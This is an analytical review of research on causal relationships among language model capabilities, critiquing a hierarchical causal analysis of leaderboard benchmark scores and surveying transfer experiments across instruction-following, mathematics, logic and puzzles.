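This affects the size of the causal weights. In the reading example, the true weights from reading ability to mathematical ability were 0.5 and 1. HCA would remove the reading part from the formulas for the mathematics score and return that score itself as the second capability. Since the score also contains reading ability directly, the weights would be 1.5 and 2. Both versions predict exactly the same scores, but their weights agree only on the difference between the groups, 0.5.

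Reading therefore affects mathematics in at least one of the groups, because two different weights can't both be zero. We can't tell how large the effect is in either group, or even whether it is positive, because the weights depend on how we define mathematical ability. If we defined it as the mathematics score minus 1.75 times the reading score, the weights would be −0.25 and 0.25.

Jin and colleagues choose among the possible mixtures by convention. They regress each recovered capability on the earlier ones and one benchmark, and pick the benchmark that gives the best fit. They then subtract the earlier capabilities so that the result matches that benchmark as closely as possible. This makes the capabilities easier to name, but it counts everything the benchmark shares with earlier capabilities as a causal effect. In the example, the method would again give weights of 1.5 and 2. It would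 give a weight of 1 for a base model in which reading ability had no effect on mathematical ability.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that more data of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity in general. An intervention that removed the effect of reading ability on mathematical ability could resolve it, because mathematical ability would then be independent of reading ability, while a mixture of the two would still depend on it. Ordinary fine-tuning may change the strength of a causal effect, but there is little reason to expect it to eliminate one.

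Missing arrows can also help. If A affects C only through B, then mixing A into B would make C depend directly on A as well, so the missing arrow from A to C rules out that mixture. HCA doesn't use missing arrows, because it assumes a full ordering in which every capability may affect every later one. LiNGCReL includes a step that tests for them, but Jin and colleagues left it out because their data fit the model only approximately.

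As a result, HCA always returns a causal order, even for capabilities that are unrelated or that correlate for some other reason. An estimated weight near zero doesn't show that a link is absent, since a different mixture would change the weight. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the full ordering is restrictive. For example, two capabilities might correlate without affecting each other while both affect a third.

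### How leaderboard data could violate the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that fine-tuning affects capabilities through independent sources. A developer with more money or better data may improve instruction-following and mathematics together, and careless training may damage both. Either would be a confounder even among models fine-tuned from the same base model.

Suppose a hidden influence either adds 10 points to both reading and mathematics or subtracts 10 from both, and each score also has its own influence of +10 or −10. Regressing mathematics on reading then gives a slope of 0.5, although neither affects the other. Testing whether the noise is independent of the predictor would reject both directions, which would warn us that something is missing. But an algorithm that only looks for the best order would still return one. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists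 several versions of LiNGAM that allow for hidden common causes, so researchers could check whether an order still holds when they allow for such causes.

Developers may also fine-tune different base models in different ways. If they often train Qwen models on instructions and mathematics together but train Llama models on one or the other, the two capabilities will be more closely related among the Qwen variants. HCA's results could then wrongly show a stronger causal effect inside Qwen models. Jin and colleagues raise a similar concern about their estimates of the average effect of fine-tuning, for which they assume that different base models receive comparable training. They consider that assumption hard to defend.

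The link from capabilities to benchmarks may also differ between base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some models have been trained more than others on benchmark-like tasks. A model that hasn't been trained on the required answer format may need strong instruction-following to score well in mathematics, while one that has may not. G would then vary between the groups, and HCA would treat the variation as a difference in causal weights. This error is particularly serious because differences between groups are HCA's main evidence about hidden capabilities.

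Scores are also unlikely to be linear in capabilities, since they bunch up near zero on hard benchmarks and near the maximum on easy ones. If only models that read well can solve any of the mathematics problems, mathematics scores will vary more among those models. The noise then depends on reading ability even if reading is the true cause, so the correct direction would fail the independence check.

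Even if all the assumptions hold, there may be too few models to tell two orders apart. Ni warns that noise close to normal carries little information about direction in a finite sample, and a source that combines many small training choices may well be close to normal. Shimizu and colleagues found that LiNGAM often failed on small simulated data sets. The base models in Jin and colleagues' main analysis have more than 150 variants each, but two others they tried have only 65 and 94.

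Near-copies of a model reduce the effective number of models further and can distort ICA's results. Fifty almost identical variants form a cluster, which makes the distribution of scores look far from normal. ICA might then find a component that separates this cluster from the other models but reflects one developer's uploads rather than a capability.

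## What order was found among language model capabilities, and does it hold?

Jin and colleagues found that general problem-solving influences instruction-following, which in turn influences mathematics. They consider the second link more stable than the first. But when they trained models on instruction-following, mathematics scores rose by only 0 to 5 points, while their published weights imply gains of 12 to 17. The leaderboard scores also fit an order in which instruction-following comes last.

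### The causal graph

The data come from the Hugging Face leaderboard, which uses six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MMLU-Pro (reasoning and knowledge), GPQA (science), MuSR (stories), IFEval (instruction-following) and the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics).

The researchers applied HCA to the fine-tuned variants of four base models and obtained these causal weights:

| Base model | General → instruction-following | General → mathematics | Instruction-following → mathematics |
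|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, raising general problem-solving by one point raises instruction-following by 2.00 points, which adds 2.00 × 0.59 = 1.18 points to mathematics. The direct effect of general problem-solving on mathematics is −0.20, so the net gain is 0.98 points. In all four base models, general problem-solving improves mathematics almost entirely through instruction-following.

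Each capability also has its own source of variation. The source for instruction-following has a standard deviation of 16 to 24 points, compared with 4 to 7 for the other two. Combined with the causal weights, these figures imply that the instruction-following source accounts for 53% to 57% of the variance in mathematics, while mathematics' own source accounts for only 21% to 38%. Taken literally, the graph implies that variants of one base model differ in mathematics mainly because they differ in how well they follow instructions.

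### What the factors contain

Each capability in the graph is a weighted sum of the six benchmark scores.

| Factor | BBH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MuSR | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Second | −0.24 | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.26 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Third | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Jin and colleagues named the first factor general problem-solving because it draws on every benchmark except IFEval. They also point out that BBH scores depend mainly on pretraining compute and change little with fine-tuning. They named the second factor after IFEval, which explains 92% of its variance once the first factor is taken into account. The third factor is almost identical to the MATH score.

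"Instruction-following" is a doubtful name for the second factor because MATH has a weight of 0.77 in it. Two variants with the same IFEval score but a 10-point difference in MATH would differ by 7.7 points in "instruction-following". HCA's ambiguity allows us to add or subtract any multiple of the first factor, but the first factor has a weight of only 0.12 on MATH. To remove MATH from the second factor, we would have to subtract more than six times the first, and the result would mostly measure weakness on the general benchmarks.

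The ambiguity matters more for the third factor, which the scores determine only up to added amounts of the first two. Jin and colleagues matched this factor to MATH, but once the other two factors were known, MATH and IFEval each explained 100% of its variance, to the nearest per cent.

We can see why from the weights. If we subtract 1.3 times the second factor from the third, MATH cancels out, IFEval gets a weight of −1.2, and the four general benchmarks get weights of about 0.3 each. Subtracting 0.8 times the first factor then removes most of the weight on the general benchmarks. The result is close to the IFEval score with its sign reversed, and it is as valid a third factor as MATH.

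The order would then be general problem-solving, a blend of instruction-following and mathematics, and then instruction-following. This order fits the scores exactly as well as the published one. The scores therefore support putting a blend of the two skills before either of them, but not instruction-following before mathematics. The blend might be the quality of post-training, since good post-training improves both skills.

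The weights also imply that mathematics training can lower IFEval scores. If the training changes only mathematics' own source, the second factor stays the same. If the four general scores also stay the same, IFEval must fall by 0.77/0.93 = 0.83 points for every point gained on MATH, or about 8 points for a 10-point gain. This may describe real variants, because training aimed at mathematics often makes models forget other skills. But it is an odd result for a hierarchy in which mathematics is supposed to have no effect on instruction-following, and it doesn't contradict the graph only because the graph's second factor is not the IFEval score.

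### How well the graph fits

The researchers began with the five base models whose variants differ along nearly the same dimensions and ran HCA on subsets of them. Leaving out Qwen2-7B gave the best fit. The largest inexactness coefficient among the remaining four is 0.04, where 0 would mean independent sources. The researchers suggest that Qwen2-7B's capabilities follow a different causal pattern.

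The four best-fitting subsets all exclude Qwen2-7B, which is some evidence that it really differs. But a smaller set of base models is easier to fit, and the researchers chose this set after seeing the results, so the coefficient of 0.04 is less convincing than if they had chosen it in advance.

Because the coefficient is based on squared weights, it can also be small when a source is moderately correlated with a wrong component. If one source gets 10% of its variance from a wrong component and the other two get none, the coefficient is 0.10/3 = 0.033, but that source's correlation with the wrong component is √0.10 = 0.32.

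The fitted sources do have correlations of this size. From the published covariances, we calculate that the sources of instruction-following and mathematics correlate at 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B. The correlation is close to zero only for Qwen2.5-14B. In the other three, something seems to raise both skills beyond what the arrow between them explains. A confounder such as better training data could do this.

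The formula for the second factor is also the least consistent across base models. A single formula leaves 13% of the relevant variation unexplained for the second factor, compared with 5% for the first and 2% for the third. The three factors together reproduce four of the benchmarks almost perfectly, but they do worse on GPQA and especially MuSR.

### Training on instruction-following

If the second arrow is causal, training a model to follow instructions should improve its mathematics. Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base models on the prompts from IFEval. According to *LIFT* (2026), IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit. The benchmark has no reference answers, so Jin's team had GPT-4 write them. They trained each model on roughly 500 examples in three passes.

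The table below shows scores before and after training, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the published causal weights.

| Base model | IFEval | MATH | MATH gain implied by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 16 |

To get the implied gain for Llama-3-8B, let *m* be the rise in MATH. IFEval rose by 38 points, so the second factor rose by 0.93 × 38 + 0.77*m*. The arrow to mathematics has a weight of 0.27, which gives

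*m* = 0.27 × (35.3 + 0.77*m*)

The solution is *m* = 9.5/0.79, or about 12. This assumes that the other four scores stay fixed, and in fact none of them changed by more than 4 points. If we instead calculate the change in each factor from all six observed scores, the implied gains are 9, 11 and 12 points. The observed gains of 0, 5 and 3 points are less than half the gains implied by either method.

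Jin and colleagues call the improvement in MATH substantial and regard it as support for the arrow. They note that the effect was larger for the Qwen models, as expected from the weights. The three gains are in the same order as the three weights, though this would happen by chance one time in six.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the weights are the wrong size than that the arrow exists. The MATH benchmark has 1,324 problems, so the difference between two Qwen scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 5-point gain is about three standard errors from zero, and the 3-point gain is less than two. The experiment also had no control group trained on unrelated text, so even the larger gain might have come from additional training of any kind.

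There are several possible reasons for the shortfall. One is that the models may have learned the test more than the skill. The training examples covered nearly all of IFEval's prompts, so a higher IFEval score doesn't show that a model would follow new instructions better. If the true gain in instruction-following was small, the graph would imply only a small gain in mathematics. The result then wouldn't refute the graph, but the experiment would hardly have tested it.

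*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) shows that IFEval is especially prone to this problem. All its constraints come from 25 templates, and many leading models score above 80% on it. On IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new kinds of constraint, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

The answers used for training may also have limited mathematics performance. The researchers told GPT-4 to give short, direct responses without explanations. A model that learned this style might write out fewer steps when solving a competition problem. Better instruction-following could then have helped with mathematics while the short answers hurt it. Training on longer answers to the same prompts would test this.

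Third, the convention for separating capabilities may have made the weights too large, as in the invented reading example. Some of the 0.27 for Llama-3-8B could therefore come from a confounder.

Pyatkin and colleagues provide a somewhat cleaner test. They trained Tülu 3, a variant of Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded meeting constraints, and did not train on the benchmark prompts.

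| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new kinds of constraint) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| BBH | 68.7 | 68.9 |

Here the skill clearly extended to new constraints, but mathematics scores on GSM8K did not improve. GSM8K is much easier than the hardest level of MATH, so the result doesn't rule out a gain on competition problems. The training also made models prioritize constraints over the task itself, and it lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3.

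Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on the IFEval prompts. Its IFEval score rose by 47 points, the largest gain, while its MATH score fell by one. Gemma-2-9B is not one of the four base models in the graph, so the result doesn't contradict their claim, but it suggests the arrow may not exist in every model family.

As further evidence, the researchers use ordinary instruction-tuned models from the leaderboard, leaving out those specialised in mathematics. These models score higher on MATH than their base models, by 6 points for Llama-3-8B, 10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 26 for Qwen2.5-14B. But general instruction data often includes mathematics problems, so these gains may have little to do with instruction-following.

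The first arrow, from general problem-solving to instruction-following, has not been tested in a comparable way. When the researchers fine-tuned models on BBH, scores barely improved, even on the questions used for training. They suggest that general problem-solving depends mainly on pretraining and is hard to change afterwards.

### Answer format

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the leaderboard had marked correct MATH answers as wrong when they weren't in the required format. Every answer originally had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Five worked examples in the prompt showed this format.

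In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with a more flexible program. MATH scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled.

Marking answers partly on format could produce an arrow from instruction-following to mathematics even if instruction-following had no effect on mathematical reasoning. A variant that copied the required format would have scored higher than one that solved the same problems but presented its answers differently. The format requirement could also explain why the arrow is stronger for Qwen models, which lost an unusually large number of marks for format.

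However, the error probably doesn't affect the published graph directly. Jin and colleagues most likely used the corrected scores, because their data include 4,576 models, more than the leaderboard had at the time of the rescoring. Format could still affect scores in other ways, for example if a model never states a final answer.

Better instruction-following doesn't always help with format either. In the leaderboard forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed pointed out that this instruction-tuned model scored much lower on MATH than its base model. The maintainers replied that it had not used the expected answer format. IFEval mainly tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, which seems to be a different skill from imitating examples in a prompt.

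Jin and colleagues think format is part of the explanation. They argue that mathematics problems require precise attention to instructions, and warn that a higher MATH score may not mean better mathematical reasoning. In that case, the causal arrow would lead to the MATH score rather than the ability it is supposed to measure. Researchers could check this by having people grade the reasoning in each answer, ignoring its format, before and after the IFEval training.

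### Changing the set of models

The researchers repeated their analysis with two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They also repeated it on the original four after removing badly tuned variants, those that scored lower on average than the pretrained model. The weight from instruction-following to mathematics changed considerably.

| Base model | Main analysis | With two more base models | Without badly tuned variants |
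|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Adding the two base models also changed the first factor from a measure of general problem-solving to a contrast between general problem-solving and more specialised skills, with positive weights on BBH and MMLU-Pro and negative weights on IFEval and MATH. Jin and colleagues explain that ICA finds two components in each base model that could serve as the first factor, and that the errors are similar whichever one HCA picks. The two added base models have few variants, so HCA's choice between the components may have been due to chance.

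The researchers conclude that the first arrow is sensitive to the choice of base models. They regard the second arrow as stable because the second and third factors kept their pattern and the weights remained higher for Qwen models than for Llama models. But if the first factor no longer measures general problem-solving, this analysis doesn't support the claim that general problem-solving comes first.

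Removing the badly tuned variants raised the largest inexactness coefficient from 0.04 to 0.13. Jin and colleagues say that the overall pattern stayed the same, but the weight from instruction-following to mathematics became negative for both Llama models. The weight from the first factor to instruction-following also became slightly negative for Qwen2.5-14B (−0.18), but was at least 0.59 for the other three models.

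They say the fit is poorer because scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro vary much less without the bad variants. This gives GPQA and MuSR, which the causal model describes less well, more influence on the first factor.

Removing variants with low average scores may have contributed to the negative weights. If every remaining model must have a good average, one that does badly on IFEval has to do better elsewhere, perhaps in mathematics. This makes the correlation between the two scores lower than it would be across all the variants. The negative weights are therefore weak evidence that instruction-following harms mathematics, but they show that the positive weights depend on which variants are in the data.

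The sign of these weights also depends partly on convention. Adding some of the second factor to the third raises all four weights by the same amount, so the scores determine only the differences in weight between base models. In all three analyses, both Qwen models have higher weights than both Llama models, which is the most stable result in the study but a narrower one than a causal order. The gap could mean that instruction-following helps mathematics more in Qwen models, or that developers more often train Qwen models on both skills together.

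The names of the factors don't carry over to every base model either. The researchers used the relationships from the main analysis to predict the factors in seven other base models. For Llama-2-7B, the predictions explained 97% of the variance in the first factor and 98% in the second. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, they were less accurate on both factors than predicting the average. The third factor was almost perfectly predictable in all seven models, as expected, because it is nearly the same as the MATH score. These predictions don't test whether the causal arrows hold in those models.

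### Other benchmarks

The researchers also applied HCA to the previous version of the leaderboard, using variants of Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They interpret the result as an order from truthfulness to general reasoning to mathematics. These three factors align best with TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K, respectively.

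General reasoning also comes before mathematics in this order, which agrees with the main result. The weight from general reasoning to mathematics is positive for all five base models, ranging from 0.42 for Llama-2-13B to 2.34 for Llama-3-8B. But the old leaderboard had no benchmark like IFEval, so its data can't confirm the arrow from instruction-following to mathematics.

It is also less clear why truthfulness should come first. In the main analysis, the researchers explain the first factor as a basic ability that comes mostly from pretraining. That explanation doesn't fit truthfulness well, because post-training often targets it. The first factor may just be whatever varies most similarly across the chosen base models.

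The MMLU results are even harder to accept as a causal order. When the researchers analysed its elementary, high-school and college mathematics tests, college mathematics came first, which they call counterintuitive. The largest inexactness coefficient was 0.02, half that of the main result, so a low coefficient does not guarantee a plausible order.

That analysis used only three base models, the minimum that HCA's identifiability theorem requires for three capabilities. A similar analysis of physics tests used four base models and had a coefficient of 0.05. Its order is easier to believe, with conceptual physics first, followed by two mixtures of high-school and college physics. Across subjects, the order was college mathematics, then electrical engineering, then college physics.

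Yet Jin and colleagues also think that MMLU as a whole measures a single "knowledge" capability. Scores on most of its 57 subjects are highly correlated, probably because larger training sets contain more text on every subject. If so, the subjects may have no causal order, although HCA would still return one.

### Evidence from later models

No independent replication of the causal graph appears to exist as of late 2026, but later studies have some bearing on it. *GTA* (2026) tested models on problems about networks of connected points, such as finding a path, and compared their scores with ratings from a public site where people vote on models' answers. QwQ-32B, a model trained for reasoning, had the lowest rating for instruction-following, below even the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But it came third on the hard network problems and was among the leaders in mathematics and programming.

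This shows that a model can be strong in mathematics without being good at following instructions. It doesn't contradict the graph, in which mathematics also has a source of its own. Reasoning training could have raised that source directly, and according to the published weights, this would even lower IFEval scores. The comparison also mixes different base models, which Jin and colleagues tried to avoid.

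All four of the original researchers worked on a follow-up, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested about 2,400 additional models on the same six benchmarks. At similar pretraining compute, pretrained models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but far below them on MATH and IFEval. This fits the idea that general problem-solving comes mostly from pretraining, while post-training improves math and instruction following. It doesn't show which of those two skills affects the other.

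The best attainable MATH scores at a given level of compute also kept rising over time, while those on most other benchmarks were fairly stable. Developers may therefore be improving models' mathematical ability in new ways, and weights estimated from older variants may not apply to current ones. The new data include models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS families, so researchers could run HCA on them without choosing base models by fit, if each family has enough variants.

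## Does changing one capability change the others?

Training one capability often changes others, but rarely in the pattern expected from a single general ability or a strict causal order. Mathematics scores rise after training on almost any kind of reasoning, while logic and puzzle scores rise mainly after training on logic and puzzles. Disabling a few neurons can affect one kind of task far more than the rest, although disabling larger targeted sets may do little more harm than disabling random ones. Forgetting or changes in answer format partly explain many of these results and almost fully explain some.

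### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining. They tested saved checkpoints on 91 small tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed 80%.

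The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. They learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation, and finally multistep problems. Liu and colleagues call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. But the agreement depends on counting a task as learned when a model's score reaches a fixed threshold. The correlations dropped substantially when the threshold was instead a set fraction of each model's own best score.

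In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the chained task no earlier than either of its component tasks. In 19 they learned it before one component, and in three they learned it before both. These exceptions suggest that models sometimes solve a chained task without the steps its designers intended, or that the scores are too noisy to show exactly when models learned each task.

Even if every model learned the component tasks before the chained task, this would not show that learning the components helps a model learn the chain. Suppose a task counts as learned at 80% accuracy, and a chain has two steps with independent errors. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the chain only 64% of the time, and it needs about 89% on each step to reach 80% on the chain. The chained task would therefore be learned later even if practice on the components did not help the model learn it.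 Models could also share an order because some tasks occur more often in the training text. Researchers could test for a causal link by removing most examples of one component from the pretraining data and checking whether this delays the chained task.

An older paper, Skill-it (Mayee Chen and colleagues, 2023), came closer to such a test. As Liu and colleagues describe it, Skill-it uses training runs to draw a graph of skills, in which an arrow from A to B means that training on data for A reduces the amount of data needed to learn B. For instance, the graph has an arrow from A to B if B takes 1,000 examples to learn alone but only 600 after training on A. Unlike an order of appearance, this definition involves an intervention, which is training on A. But the skills are clusters of training data, so an arrow may mean only that the data for A already contain some practice at B. The arrows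 also describe how fast a model learns B, whereas those in Jin and colleagues' leaderboard graph describe how well a model performs.

### Training the parts and training the whole

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li et al., September 2026) compared training on single steps with training on whole tasks. The tasks involved data structures, which are ways for programs to organize information. For example, a single step might be inserting one number into a list, and a whole task might be a series of insertions and deletions. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one kind or the other for the same number of training steps. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

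Training on whole tasks improved performance on both kinds of task. Training on single steps often improved performance on single steps, but it helped only marginally on long series of insertions and little or not at all on series that mixed insertions with deletions. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same asymmetry on the mixed series.

This result is surprising because fewer errors per step should help a great deal over a long series. If errors are independent, cutting the error rate from 4% to 2% per step raises the chance of completing 20 steps from 44% to 67%. The lack of such a gain suggests that something else limits performance on the whole task, such as how well the model keeps track of the data structure after each change. He et al. similarly argue that whole tasks lead the model into situations that are rare in single-step training, so a low error rate in training doesn't guarantee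 a low one in those situations.

The most complex task required the model to combine results from separate branches of a calculation. The gap between the two kinds of training was largest on this task, but every version of the model was already close to perfect on the single steps. Single-step training could barely improve them, so its failure to transfer is weak evidence about whether skill at the single steps supports skill at the full task.

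Whole tasks include practice at every part, so when training on them improves the parts, that isn't evidence that ability at the whole task causes ability at its parts. A better test of transfer is a task that needs a skill absent from the training. In tests of this kind by He and colleagues, training on whole tasks only modestly improved performance on data structures with several dimensions and on stories that the model had to translate into formal problems.

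### Subskills that do not help

In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) trained two skills that logic textbooks treat as the basis of a third. The first is symbolisation, or translating a sentence into a logical formula. The second is building a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. Someone with both skills should be better at the third, judging validity, which here meant choosing which of six conclusions follow from the premises.

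They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100,000 examples of each skill, separately and together, and tested it on 300 questions of each type. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Symbolisation | Countermodels | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Symbolisation | 95.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| Countermodels | 4.3 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| Both | 95.7 | 22.7 | 21.3 |

Symbolisation improved a lot, but validity rose by only 3 points, which could be due to chance with 300 questions. After training on both skills, validity fell by 15 points.

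Accuracy fell from 36.7% for the original model to 21.3% for the model trained on both skills, almost entirely because the trained model often didn't choose an answer. It chose one in only 61.0% of its responses, compared with 97.3% for the original. When they did choose, the trained model was right 35.0% of the time and the original 37.7%. Many of the trained model's other responses copied out the options or produced long chains of formulas without picking one. Without this breakdown, the result would look like evidence that logical training harms logical judgment.

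The experiment doesn't show that the subskills are irrelevant to validity. The model still failed to build more than three quarters of the countermodels, and the training data contained no examples that connected the two skills to a validity question. But models can judge validity without being able to build countermodels, as GPT-4o did when it scored 86.3% on validity and 10.0% on countermodels.

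*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a related skill, finding counterexamples to mathematical statements. Training a model on this skill raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 13% to as much as 65%, although the training included no problems from that benchmark. The paper attributes the transfer to reinforcement learning, not to the earlier fine-tuning. Because the starting score was so low, part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish a solution and state an answer.

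### Does mathematics training improve other abilities?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They used ordinary fine-tuning to train one copy to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

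| Benchmark | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies gained about 25 points in mathematics, but the fine-tuned copy lost 27 points on instruction following, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning hardly changed. If better mathematics had caused the change in instruction following, two similar gains in mathematics should have had similar effects. Most of the difference must therefore come from other effects of the training. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's word choices much more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics.

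According to the causal weights estimated from the leaderboard, a model loses 0.83 points of IFEval for each point it gains on MATH, if its general scores stay the same. The fine-tuned copy lost IFEval points at roughly that rate, but the copy trained by reinforcement learning lost none. So a weight like this may describe how people usually train models rather than how one capability affects another. The comparison is loose, because the base model and the problems are different and the general scores did change.

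The gains after reinforcement learning are also a problem for a graph in which mathematics comes last. If that graph is right, training on mathematics should leave science and programming unchanged, but science rose by 15 points and programming by 11. The graph could still be right if the training also raised an earlier capability, such as general problem-solving, but then the experiment did not change mathematics alone.

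Later studies weaken the contrast between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on long worked solutions first lowers performance in other fields and later raises it, so a researcher who stops training early may wrongly conclude that nothing transfers. Checked, high-quality solutions gave consistent gains, while poor ones lowered performance broadly. Training on a simple arithmetic game taught stronger models a general habit of going back to correct mistakes, while weaker models copied only the length of the answers. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can transfer as well as reinforcement learning does, given enough data from a suitable source.

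Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee broad gains. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone kept a more balanced mix of skills than a fine-tuned one, but its gains outside mathematics were limited. Keeping a skill is weaker evidence of a causal link than improving it, because a skill that the training didn't affect would also stay the same.

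### Transfer among four domains

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fuller comparison in *When Domains Interact*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base separately on each of four domains, with 5,000 problems per domain, and tested it on all the others. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows gains in percentage points.

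| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved logic only 12% as much as training on logic did. If we read the table as a causal graph, logic would come before mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry instead arises because the model saw a lot of mathematics in pretraining but little of this kind of logic. Almost any reinforcement learning could then bring out mathematical ability the model already had, while it would have had to learn logic and puzzles from scratch.

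The science column is hard to interpret because the model started at about 10% on GPQA, a four-option test on which guessing would score 25%. It was probably failing to give a readable answer to many questions. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6% and training on logic raised it to 21.5%. Both scores are below the guessing rate, so the gains could come entirely from giving readable answers to more questions. Training on science (36.9%) and puzzles (29.2%) took the model above the guessing rate.

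Experiments with random rewards show how large such indirect effects can be. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes how researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, which gave no information about which answers were right. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The mathematics gains in the table, 18 to 26 points, are about as large as the Qwen model's gain from random rewards. The comparison is not exact because the table's results come from a different Qwen model, but the four-domain experiment needed a control group with random rewards.

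Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. They may strengthen something the model already does, such as writing out code while it reasons, or the test problems may have been in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it could not have memorised, and only correct rewards steadily improved its performance.

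*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the first explanation for another model. The experimenters gave an OLMo-2 model strings of random text with random rewards, sometimes after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer. The results differed sharply with and without the instruction. According to the paper, random rewards can make useful behaviour more frequent if the instruction already prompts the model to produce it.

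Transfer to mathematics is more convincing when the problems are hard. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. By contrast, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a recent competition. The puzzle training can't have taught the model new mathematical facts, so it probably improved skills that puzzles and mathematics share, such as checking cases or abandoning a bad approach.

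### Disabling selected neurons

Researchers can also damage part of a model and see which abilities get worse. They usually do this by ablation, which means setting the activity of chosen neurons to zero or replacing it with activity from another input. If arithmetic and reading depend on one general mechanism, damaging it should harm both. The main control is to disable the same number of randomly chosen neurons, because disabling almost any large enough set of neurons will harm a network.

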